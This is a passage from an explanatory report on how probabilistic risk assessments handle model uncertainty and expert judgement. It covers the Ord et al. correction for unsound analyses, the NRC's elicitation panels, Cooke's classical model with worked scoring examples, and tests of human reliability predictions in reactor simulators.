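Instead of reporting several results, an analyst can give each rival model a weight and take the average:

P(X) = w₁P(X|M₁) + w₂P(X|M₂) + …

Here X is the accident, M₁ and M₂ are the models, and the weights add up to one. If the independence model gets a weight of 90 percent and the beta-factor model 10 percent, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00108, or about 0.0002. A 10 percent weight on the more pessimistic model doubles the independence model's estimate, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

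Observations can correct the weights through Bayes' rule, but only slowly when failures are rare. Suppose an analyst gives the two models equal weight and then sees 300 demands with no joint failure. The weight on independence rises only from 50 to 57 percent.

The meaning of the weights is also unclear. The formula treats each weight as the probability that its model is true, and assumes that exactly one model is true. But the beta-factor model is an approximation, and nobody believes that pumps are perfectly independent, so strictly both weights should be zero. An analyst could instead treat a weight as the probability that its model is the best one available, but the best available model may still give a poor estimate. With enough data, Bayes' rule will put nearly all the weight on whichever model fits best, even if every model on the list omits the same failure. The weights also depend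 on how the analyst draws up the list, since adding a near-copy of one model and weighting all the models equally gives that model's assumptions more influence.

The NRC names NUREG-1150 and a procedure for estimating earthquake hazards as notable exceptions to the usual practice of choosing one model. Analysts can also report bounds. Bui and colleagues, who generally had no direct data to validate their simulation, combined several candidate versions of it and reported a probability box, which gives upper and lower limits for the probability distribution.

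Zio and Apostolakis (1996), in *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts*, compared weighting with a method that needs only one model. The analyst picks a reference model and multiplies its prediction by an adjustment factor (or adds a correction):

y = E × y*

Here y* is the reference model's prediction, and E is a probability distribution for the factor by which it may be off. Suppose the reference model treats the pumps as independent and gives 0.0001. Experts think the true value is probably about five times that, and they are 90 percent sure that it lies between 1 and 25 times the prediction. If E is lognormal, its average is about 8, which raises the estimate to 0.0008.

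This avoids needing a complete list of models, but the factor may not carry over to a different design. With three independent pumps, the reference model gives one in a million, and the same factor raises that to eight in a million. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the right answer is about 1,000 in a million. The experts would have to estimate a new factor for the new design, and to do that well they would need to consider the shared cause the reference model leaves out.

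Zio and Apostolakis applied the two methods to models of how groundwater carries contaminants through fractured rock at a nuclear waste repository. Experts had to judge these models because the time and distance scales made them hard to validate. The paper presents both methods as aids to sensitivity analysis and to questioning experts, a more modest aim than producing a correct final probability.

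Where there are measurements, an analyst can learn the correction from them. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the standard version of this method in 2001:

z(x) = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

The measurement z under conditions x equals the computer model's output η, scaled by ρ, plus a discrepancy term δ and random measurement error e. The output depends on the model's uncertain settings, θ. The method estimates δ from the gaps between predictions and measurements, assuming that similar conditions produce similar gaps. For example, if a model predicts coolant temperatures that are 8, 10 and 12 degrees too low at 40, 50 and 60 percent power, its prediction at 55 percent power should be corrected upward by about 11 degrees.

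The method works best within the model's validation range. Far from any measurement, the result depends on what the analyst assumed about the discrepancy term δ beforehand. Even within the range, a wrong setting can fit the data as well as the right one if the discrepancy term compensates for the error. Engineers can therefore use the method for parts of a plant that they can test, but there are far too few core melts to estimate a discrepancy term for the whole PRA.

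### The chance that the whole analysis is unsound

With the methods above, an analyst must have at least some idea of where the model might be wrong or some data to compare it with. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider errors that nobody has noticed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. A risk report estimates P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The decision-maker needs P(X):

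P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 10 percent chance that the report is wrong, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001009

or about one in 10,000. This is 100 times the report's figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a billion instead, the total would hardly change.

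The same correction matters much less for higher estimates. With the same 10 percent chance that the model is wrong, and the same one-in-a-thousand risk if it is, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate rises from 50 to 145 core melts per million reactor-years, which is within the study's stated range. The correction would slightly lower an estimate of one in a hundred. Ord and colleagues point out that almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher, in answer to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well reduce the risk.

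To estimate how often an analysis is unsound, they divide it into theory, model and calculation:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model derived from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was inadequate. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model was inadequate. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues' example of a calculation error is the NASA Mars spacecraft lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

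The evidence on error rates is suggestive but indirect. One statistical analysis implied that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. None of these is an error rate for risk assessments, and a rounding error seldom overturns a paper's conclusion.

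Both P(not A) and P(X|not A) depend on what counts as an unsound PRA. A PRA with thousands of accident paths almost certainly contains some mistake, so if any mistake makes it unsound, P(not A) is close to one. But most mistakes are harmless, so P(X|not A) would then be close to the original estimate. If only errors large enough to matter make a PRA unsound, P(not A) is smaller and P(X|not A) is larger. Combining the high P(not A) from the first definition with the high P(X|not A) from the second exaggerates the total risk.

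A safety argument can be flawed without the system being dangerous, as a case from particle physics shows. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3 percent, far larger than the estimated risk. Five years after the collider started running, two other researchers found a flaw. The safety case relied on planets and stars having survived natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, the two researchers put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

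### Whether the added numbers are only guesses

The 10 percent and the one in a thousand are guesses. The table shows the total risk, per million, for other guesses when the report's own figure is one in a million.

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Risk if wrong is 1 in 100,000 | Risk if wrong is 1 in 1,000 | Risk if wrong is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 101 | 1,001 |
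| 30% | 3.7 | 301 | 3,001 |

The results differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, so the objection holds for the total. It would be a mistake to compare the estimate of one in 10,000 with a safety limit as if the estimate were a measured value.

But the objection does not justify the original figure. Anyone who keeps using one in a million is implicitly claiming that the second term is much smaller than that. With a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong, the risk in that case would have to be well under one in 100,000, and that claim needs an argument too. Leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero. Some AI risk models do this for routes to harm that they don't describe, whereas NASA has added an explicit margin for unknown risks to some estimates.

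Ord and colleagues apply the formula this way to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They say that nobody had given a substantive argument that it was below that level, but they do not claim that it was higher.

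A defender of the collider could reply that a flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. If there was little reason to expect a disaster before anyone made the argument, there is little reason to expect one after it fails. Ord and colleagues say something similar about dropping a pencil, which their formula might seem to forbid. Dropping the pencil seems no more dangerous than not dropping it, because there is no plausible mechanism by which it could destroy the world. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the collider has a plausible mechanism for disaster, and how likely the disaster would seem to someone who had never read the safety report.

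For some technologies, operating experience can limit how high the risk could be if the model is wrong. If someone gave the Reactor Safety Study a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, and in that case used the upper limit supported by experience at the time, one core melt per 220 reactor-years, that possibility alone would contribute as many as 450 core melts per million reactor-years. This is nine times the study's estimate. A technology with no operating record has no such limit, so the risk if the model is wrong is hardest to estimate when the model is also hardest to check.

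Ord and colleagues also consider that their own argument might be wrong. In their main example, the formula raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million. They say that even someone 90 percent sure the argument is mistaken should estimate about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure. This defence of the formula works, but it takes the one in a million as given, and that number came from two illustrative guesses.

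The second term shrinks if another argument for safety does not depend on the first. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three such arguments. First, any black hole should decay at once. Second, a black hole that did not decay should be unable to lose its electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Third, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars under cosmic-ray bombardment would rule out a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly.

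But arguments can share flaws, just as pumps can share causes of failure. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, both are unsound 1 percent of the time. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both, the beta-factor formula gives 1.8 percent. Arguments from the same research group, or from the same theory, probably share more than that. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend having other people repeat the calculations, using different theories and models, and setting up a separate team to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest comparing the number of smaller, more common accidents that a model predicts with the number that happen.

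## Turning expert judgement into probabilities, and scoring the experts

When records are too short, analysts have to get the numbers for a risk model from specialists. These numbers include the weights on rival models and many ordinary inputs, such as how far the pressure in a containment building would rise if molten fuel burst out of the reactor vessel. Expert elicitation is a procedure for turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. Unlike a simple poll, it has rules for how to choose the experts, what evidence to show them, how they state their uncertainty and how an analyst combines their answers.

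### The panels for NUREG-1150

The NRC developed an elaborate procedure of this kind for NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of five plants. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, wrote that criticism of earlier work had shown that principles were needed for collecting and using expert opinion. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the new process also allowed a full uncertainty analysis, which the Reactor Safety Study had lacked.

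A PRA has thousands of inputs, so the analysts first reserved the panels for questions that were likely to matter most to the plants' risk and that they could not settle with data or calculation. They then set up seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. They wanted a mixture because the choice of experts can largely determine the answer. Space Shuttle managers and engineers, for example, gave very different estimates of the Shuttle's risk.

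The experts received training in stating their beliefs as probabilities and avoiding common errors, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. The analysts then presented each issue with the relevant evidence and suggested how to break it into smaller questions. For example, an expert might use three steps to estimate how likely the containment is to fail when the vessel does (the numbers are invented). The expert gives a 30 percent chance that the vessel is still at high pressure when it fails, a 20 percent chance that the escaping fuel then heats the containment severely, and a 50 percent chance that the containment fails if that happens. Multiplying these gives 3 percent. Another expert may arrive at 15 percent only because they answered the second question differently, which shows the panel that they should discuss that question.

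The experts worked on the issues separately and met again to present their analyses, but did not have to agree. An elicitation specialist and a technical analyst then interviewed each expert privately and recorded the expert's probabilities and reasoning. Finally, the analysts recombined the parts of each analysis, averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, and asked each expert to check the written record.

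This procedure answered one of the main complaints about the Reactor Safety Study, because a reviewer could now see where a number came from and why an expert believed it. It did not show that the numbers were right. Most of the questions concerned events inside a melting reactor, and nobody has since observed enough such events to score the panels.

### The range of informed views on earthquakes

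In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each studied earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and got widely different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then spent four years working out how such studies should use experts. Its most important conclusion, in a 1997 report for the NRC, was that studies differed for procedural rather than technical reasons.

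SSHAC proposed that a study should represent the range of views in the informed technical community, meaning the views specialists in the field would hold if they had all examined the same evidence and discussed it. A panel is a sample of that community, so if one of five members holds a view that almost nobody outside the panel shares, the study need not give it a weight of one fifth. In the simpler studies, a technical integrator reviews the literature, consults specialists and builds the distribution. In the most demanding studies, a technical facilitator and integrator runs a panel whose members first argue for particular models and then assess all the models impartially.

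The NRC later reworded this goal, and its 2018 guidance states it as the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The guidance keeps SSHAC's four levels of study, which differ mainly in how many people take part and how much they interact. At every level, independent reviewers follow the work from start to finish and must confirm in a closing letter that the study considered the relevant data and models without bias. To check whether new evidence has made a study out of date, a later team can do a quick study at the lowest level and compare the results.

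The new wording makes it harder to mistake the exercise for an opinion survey, but somebody still has to decide which interpretations are defensible. A distribution can also represent the informed community's views perfectly when those views are wrong. SSHAC's reviewers check that nobody has ignored a serious model, but not whether the experts' past probabilities matched what happened.

The NRC has since written guidance for elicitation on other subjects. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) recommends a formal process for estimating the inputs to risk models, based partly on lessons from three pilot applications.

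### Twelve experts on pipe breaks

US reactors must be able to cool their cores after a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Regulators suspected such a break was so unlikely that plants were spending money to prepare for the wrong accident, and they considered basing the requirement on a smaller break. To choose the size, they needed to know how often breaks of each size occur, but only breaks in the smallest of their six size categories had ever happened. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) describes how a panel estimated how often the others would occur.

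The staff listed 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of experience. At the first meeting, the panel and some of the staff took a quiz about the number of older American men and how many of them had various diseases. For each question they gave a median and a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. Only 206 of the 299 ranges (69 percent) contained it. The group as a whole did better. On 10 of the 12 questions about ratios, such as how much more common a disease was in one age group than in another, the right answer was within the middle half of the group's answers, according to the NRC's minutes. The same was true of four of the six questions about absolute rates.

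The organisers had designed the main elicitation around ratios, which they had expected to be easier. A few panel members calculated break frequencies for some precisely defined base cases, using operating records or computer models of crack growth. Each expert then estimated, in day-long private interviews, how much more or less often other pipes would break than those in the base cases. They gave a median, an upper bound and a lower bound, and explained their reasons.

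For the smallest breaks, the NRC could compare the panel's estimates with operating experience. For boiling water reactors, the panel estimated 650 breaks per million reactor-years, and the recorded rate was 550. For pressurised water reactors, the estimate was twice the recorded rate, or five times if breaks in steam generator tubes are left out. The NRC attributed the fivefold difference to the panel's concern about a form of corrosion cracking. The comparison is a weak test because many of the experts had started from base cases derived from the same operating record. It also provides little evidence about the estimates for the largest breaks, where the panel had to extrapolate furthest and its members disagreed most.

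### How the averaging changed the answer

The panel's combined estimates depended more on how the NRC averaged them than on any other choice it tested. For breaks at least seven inches across in a boiling water reactor, the geometric mean of the experts' estimates was 7.3 per million years. Averaging their probability distributions instead gave 260 per million years, about 36 times as high. One expert's very high estimate caused most of the difference.

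The geometric mean, which the Reactor Safety Study's team had used for its control rods, keeps one extreme estimate from dominating, but it can produce a range that every expert considers unlikely. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a frequency lies between 1 and 4 per million years, and another is 90 percent sure that it lies between 100 and 400. The geometric means of their bounds are 10 and 40, and each expert gives that range at most a 10 percent chance of containing the true frequency. Averaging the two distributions keeps both experts' ranges, but the resulting mean depends almost entirely on the second expert.

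Neither method shows whether the lone pessimist on the pipe panel had noticed something the others missed. The NRC chose the geometric mean for its summary figures because it stayed close to the median expert's estimate, but declined to recommend one set of figures for every use. Its staff looked at the results of all the methods when they chose a break size for the proposed rule. They would have had better grounds for choosing among the experts if they had known whose judgement was more reliable.

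### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 1988. In Cooke's classical model, the experts answer seed questions as well as the questions of interest. Seed questions come from the experts' field and have answers that the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, each expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

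The calibration score measures how well those probabilities fit the answers to the seed questions. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in the four ranges, and p₁ to p₄ are the stated probabilities, the mismatch is

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty range adds zero to D. With n seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2nD. This is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch through luck. A score near one indicates a good fit, and a score of 0.001 means luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

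An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst marks out an interval that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of 10 percent at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this interval that the expert's four ranges take up, the information score is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

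An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores zero, and the score rises as the expert concentrates the probability in a smaller part of the interval. For quantities that vary by factors of ten or more, the analyst measures the interval on a logarithmic scale.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest score. In the long run, experts maximize their expected weight by stating what they believe, which removes one incentive to exaggerate or hedge.

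### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose two experts, A and B, answer ten seed questions. The table shows where the true answers fell.

| Position of the true answer | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th percentile to median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

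A's 90 percent ranges contained nine of the ten answers and B's contained four. For A, D is 0.075, so 2nD is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. For B, D is 0.75, so 2nD is 15 and the score is 0.0018.

One of the questions was how many pump failures a group of plants recorded in a year, and the true answer was 40. A's three percentiles were 10, 30 and 60, and B's were 90, 100 and 110. These values span 10 to 110, and adding a margin of 10 at each end gives an interval from 0 to 120. A's percentiles divide the interval into ranges of 10, 20, 30 and 60, which gives an information score of 0.57. B's divide it into ranges of 90, 10, 10 and 10, which gives a score of 1.36.

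If these are also their average information scores, A's product is 0.39 and B's is 0.0024. A gets 99.4 percent of the weight and B gets 0.6 percent, or nothing if the cutoff is above B's calibration score. If A then says that a valve has a 20 percent chance of failing in an accident and B says 2 percent, the weighted average is 19.9 percent, compared with 11 percent under equal weights.

B was more than twice as informative, but this hardly mattered because the calibration scores differed by a factor of nearly 400. This is typical of the method, in which information mainly separates experts whose calibration is similar. Ten questions are also few for such a sensitive score. If one more answer had fallen below A's range instead of above the median, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30.

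### Whether the weights improve predictions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collected 33 professional studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects ranging from volcanic eruptions to invasive fish. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate, meaning well calibrated. In 7 of the 33 studies, even the best-calibrated expert failed a calibration test at the 5 percent level.

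An equally weighted average of the experts' distributions did surprisingly well. It failed the same test in only one study, because averaging distributions produces wide ranges that offset some of the experts' overconfidence. Averaging the experts' percentiles failed in 18 studies. The NRC's geometric means average percentiles on a logarithmic scale, so its summary figures for pipe breaks may also understate the uncertainty. The NRC widened the ranges of the panel members who had given the narrowest ones, but this raised the estimates only modestly.

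Colson and Cooke scored the combined judgements on the same seed questions used to set the weights, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weights because it tests them on the data used to calculate them. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and score the combined judgements on the rest.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first tried this in 2008 by hiding one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Two other critics, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

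Cooke replied that hiding one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave an example with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight, and their combined forecast gives heads a 50 percent chance. If the analyst hides one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast is then tested on the hidden tail, but gives tails only a 32 percent chance. Hiding a head causes the same problem in reverse. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much the bias affected Clemen's result.

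Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20 percent, for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. In one study, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the full set of questions but less than half as high on the questions left out of the weighting. Performance weights tended to help most where at least one expert was well calibrated.

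On the hidden questions, performance weights got a higher combined score than equal weights only because their distributions were narrower. They gave about twice as much information, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. Colson and Cooke regard this loss of calibration as small, since individual experts' scores often differ by factors of thousands. The trade-off is reasonable for many decisions. But for someone comparing a risk with a safety limit, a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, which is a good reason to calculate the answer with both sets of weights.

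The tests also had little power in any single study, because with ten seed questions the hidden set contained only two. The evidence for performance weights comes from combining many studies. Cooke, who helped run the test, also invented the method. Still, this is much more evidence than anyone has for the probabilities from NUREG-1150 or a SSHAC study, where the organisers did not score their experts.

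### What seed questions cannot test

All of this evidence is about how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions of interest, because experts are consulted when answers are hard to get. An analyst who uses the weights for an unprecedented accident must assume that experts who judge seed questions well also judge that accident well.

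The assumption is more plausible when the seed questions resemble the target questions. An expert who accurately estimates the number of small leaks probably knows the operating record, and that knowledge should help with estimating slightly larger leaks. It may not help with estimating the chance of a large pipe break caused by a kind of corrosion that has yet to appear. That estimate requires understanding the physics of the metal, and an expert who remembers leak counts less well could be better at it.

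Calibration can vary even within one short quiz. In the pipe panel's training, 82 percent of the ranges contained the true number of older men, but only 61 percent contained the true rates of disease. The NRC thought the group understood population figures better. A good score on the population question would have been a poor guide to the other answers, although one question is limited evidence.

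Seed questions also cannot test very small probabilities. Ten of them can show that an expert's 90 percent ranges are right only 40 percent of the time, but not whether events the expert calls one in a million actually happen once in a thousand times. By the 3/n rule, supporting the one-in-a-million figure would take about three million such predictions without a single occurrence. Risk models in both nuclear power and AI nevertheless use expert judgements about rare events. In AI, the estimates may come from AI systems or from people following the IDEA protocol, who make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them privately.

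Seed questions are more useful for rejecting experts than for approving them. If an expert's ranges are badly overconfident on familiar quantities, there is little reason to expect them to be better on unfamiliar ones. A good score removes that objection, but it doesn't show that the expert can foresee a new kind of accident.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that experts make different errors. Suppose the errors of n experts are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as that of

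n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Twelve experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. At that correlation, no panel can be worth more than two, however large it is.

The same applies to failures that experts overlook. If each expert has a 20 percent chance of missing an important way for a pipe to fail, and half of the oversights have a shared source, the beta-factor formula gives an 11 percent chance that two experts both miss it and a 10 percent chance that a group of ten all miss it.

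To limit dependence between the experts, the organisers of the pipe study chose people from different countries and employers, and interviewed them separately so that nobody would give way to the group. But the experts had read the same background material, attended the same meetings, and started from base cases that a few of their colleagues had calculated. In theory, only the ratios mattered, so the frequency of a base case should not have influenced anyone's answers. However, according to the NRC's minutes, the panel members said that their ratios might be quite different if the base case happened once in a hundred years rather than once in a hundred million.

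The NRC started from the premise that the panel as a whole had no significant systematic bias, and it cited the training quiz results in support. But the quiz was about the health of older men, and a group that is unbiased on that subject can still share a mistaken belief about how metal cracks. The experts tried to allow for the unknown by including unanticipated forms of damage among the causes they listed. Much of the increase they forecast for the largest breaks in ageing plants came from this possibility and from general uncertainty about the future.

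Cooke's weights do not correct for shared training or sources either, because the model scores each expert separately. If two experts trained in the same laboratory and give nearly identical answers, they will get similar scores and their shared view will count twice. Asking experts for their reasons and sources, as the NRC's interviewers did, helps an analyst judge how much weight to give their agreement. If eleven of twelve experts rely on the same database of leaks, their agreement mostly reflects what the database contains.

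## Testing parts of a model in simulators and experiments

Engineers can't wait long enough to check that an accident happens only once in a million years, but they can test many of the smaller estimates behind that figure by reproducing the events involved. They can put a crew in a control-room simulator, drain a small model of a reactor, or fire pieces of foam at a heat shield.

For the reactor that loses its grid connection, the estimate of 14 core-damaging accidents per million years assumed that the crew would fail to restore the grid in time in 20 percent of cases. A simulator could test that assumption. If half the crews failed, the estimate would rise to 35 per million years. If 20 percent failed, the assumption would look reasonable, but the test would provide no evidence about the figures for grid failures and backup power.

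A model can be badly wrong even if every part has passed a test. Suppose an accident path multiplies ten inputs, and tests have made engineers 90 percent sure of each to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the engineers can be 90 percent sure of the product only to within a factor of nine. If every input is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 1,000. Separate tests can also miss dependencies. A storm that brings down the grid may also delay the crew, and engineers who tested crews only in good weather would miss that delay. Testing parts also cannot reveal an accident path that the analysts left out.

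A failed test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one, because a failure shows that a number needs correcting, while a pass removes one reason for doubt only under the conditions tested.

### Predicting how crews will cope

Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how often people fail to take a required action. Analysts typically rate conditions such as time pressure, training and instrument quality, then convert the ratings into a probability of failure. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the first major comparison of such predictions with what operating crews did in simulated accidents. The earlier Ispra exercises had compared analysts with one another, and *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* identifies the comparison with crew data as the most notable difference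 from earlier benchmarks.

Fourteen crews of licensed operators took part, using a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor at Halden in Norway. In one type of accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find the damaged generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to cool the reactor directly by pumping water in and letting it out through valves, which operators call bleed and feed. Each accident had a simple version and a complicated one, in which some of the instruments that normally guide the crew failed or gave misleading readings. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the probability of failure for 15 actions, producing 14 sets of predictions.

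The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results. This separation matters because human reliability methods have many adjustable ratings, and an analyst who already knew that half the crews had failed could probably find ratings that gave a 50 percent chance of failure.

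A test with only 14 crews can expose some bad predictions. According to the NRC's summary, every crew found and isolated the broken steam generator in the simple version, but seven of the 14 failed in the complicated one. One team had predicted a 2 percent chance of failure in the complicated version. If that were right and the crews failed independently, the chance of seven or more failures would be about four in a billion.

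For easy actions, 14 crews were too few to test the predicted failure probabilities precisely. When no crew failed, the NRC's 90 percent range for the failure probability ran from 0.0001 to 0.13, so two predictions could differ by a factor of a thousand and both fit the data. The organisers therefore also ranked the actions by difficulty, using delays and signs of confusion as well as failures, and gave more weight to whether the predictions followed the same order.

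Taken together, the predictions ranked the four hardest actions in the tube-break scenarios correctly but barely distinguished among the easier ones. In the scenarios with lost water supply, the teams correctly expected the complicated version to be harder but tended to misorder the actions within each version. Many individual analyses did not match the observed order. The numbers varied more than the rankings. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the rest differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube-break scenarios and by a factor of ten or slightly more in the others.

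Many predicted failure probabilities were too low for the hardest actions, and underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the tube-break scenarios, one team had predicted a 2.5 percent chance of failure for the hardest action, which every crew failed. The team used the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure (ASEP), a simplified method that its developer had said would generally give cautious estimates. The team assumed that crews had finished diagnosing the problem once they opened the right emergency procedure, but crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they worked through the steps. The NRC found that no method was consistently cautious or optimistic, and warned regulators against assuming that any particular method gives a safe upper estimate.

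The analysts also assumed too much dependence between failures, whereas engineers often assume too little for pumps. In the complicated scenario, seven of the ten crews with usable data missed the first deadline for starting bleed and feed. Most analyst teams had applied a rule that a first failure makes the next one more likely, but all seven crews met the later deadline, before the core would have been damaged. One team had predicted a 31 percent chance of failure at this second stage. If that figure were right, all seven crews would still succeed about 7 percent of the time, so the results are only modest evidence against it. The NRC attributed the crews' recovery to the new information operators get as the state of the plant changes.

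Analysts using methods that describe how a crew might go wrong often anticipated what happened, though their estimates of failure rates were not necessarily more accurate. In the tube-break scenarios, most of the estimates from a team using one such method, ATHEANA, were a poor match for the crews' actual failure rates. The team adjusted its analysis after seeing those results and came very close in the next round. It made the second predictions blind too, but for the same crews in the same simulator, so they are weaker evidence of how the team would do at another plant.

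### When analysts use the same method

Almost every team at Halden used a different method, so a bad prediction could have come from the method or from the people using it. The NRC ran a smaller follow-up at the South Texas Project nuclear plant to separate these two causes. The follow-up was also meant to confirm and expand on the Halden findings (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*). Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams on each. They could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers, which the Halden teams could not do. Four crews then faced three scenarios.

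| Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump after a loss of cooling | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a broken steam generator after an earlier loss of its water supply | 3 of 4 |
| Start bleed and feed | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a broken steam generator with no other complications | 0 of 3 |

Most predicted probabilities of failure rose with difficulty, although some teams rated the second action more likely to fail than the first, and several underestimated the first. All nine teams gave the last action the lowest probability of failure, but their estimates for it differed by a factor of about 1,000. At least one team must therefore have been wrong by a factor of 30 or more, and the success of three crews is not enough to tell which.

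Estimates from teams using the same method were generally within a factor of ten of each other. The spread was smaller than at Halden, perhaps because several analysts had taken part in both studies or because the plant visits helped. But teams sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons, and the NRC thought some of the agreement might have been luck. One team might attribute most of the risk to operators misreading the situation, and another to slips in carrying out the right response. A plant's owner would address the first with better instruments or training in diagnosis, and the second with simpler controls.

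Some differences came from the analysts rather than the method. Of the two ASEP teams, one kept closely to the instructions and the other went beyond them, which helped it see how complications would delay a diagnosis. A team using another method misunderstood the definition of an action and gave it far too low a probability. The study showed that a method's good result may depend on who applied it, but with two or three teams per method, it had too few teams to determine which method was best.

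### Scaled-down reactors

PRAs also depend on accident codes, programs that calculate pressures, temperatures and water levels during an accident. Analysts use them to decide, for example, whether the plant needs one emergency pump or two to keep the core cool. A code divides the plant into small volumes and tracks the mass, energy and momentum in each. It uses formulas fitted to experiments for details such as how steam drags water along.

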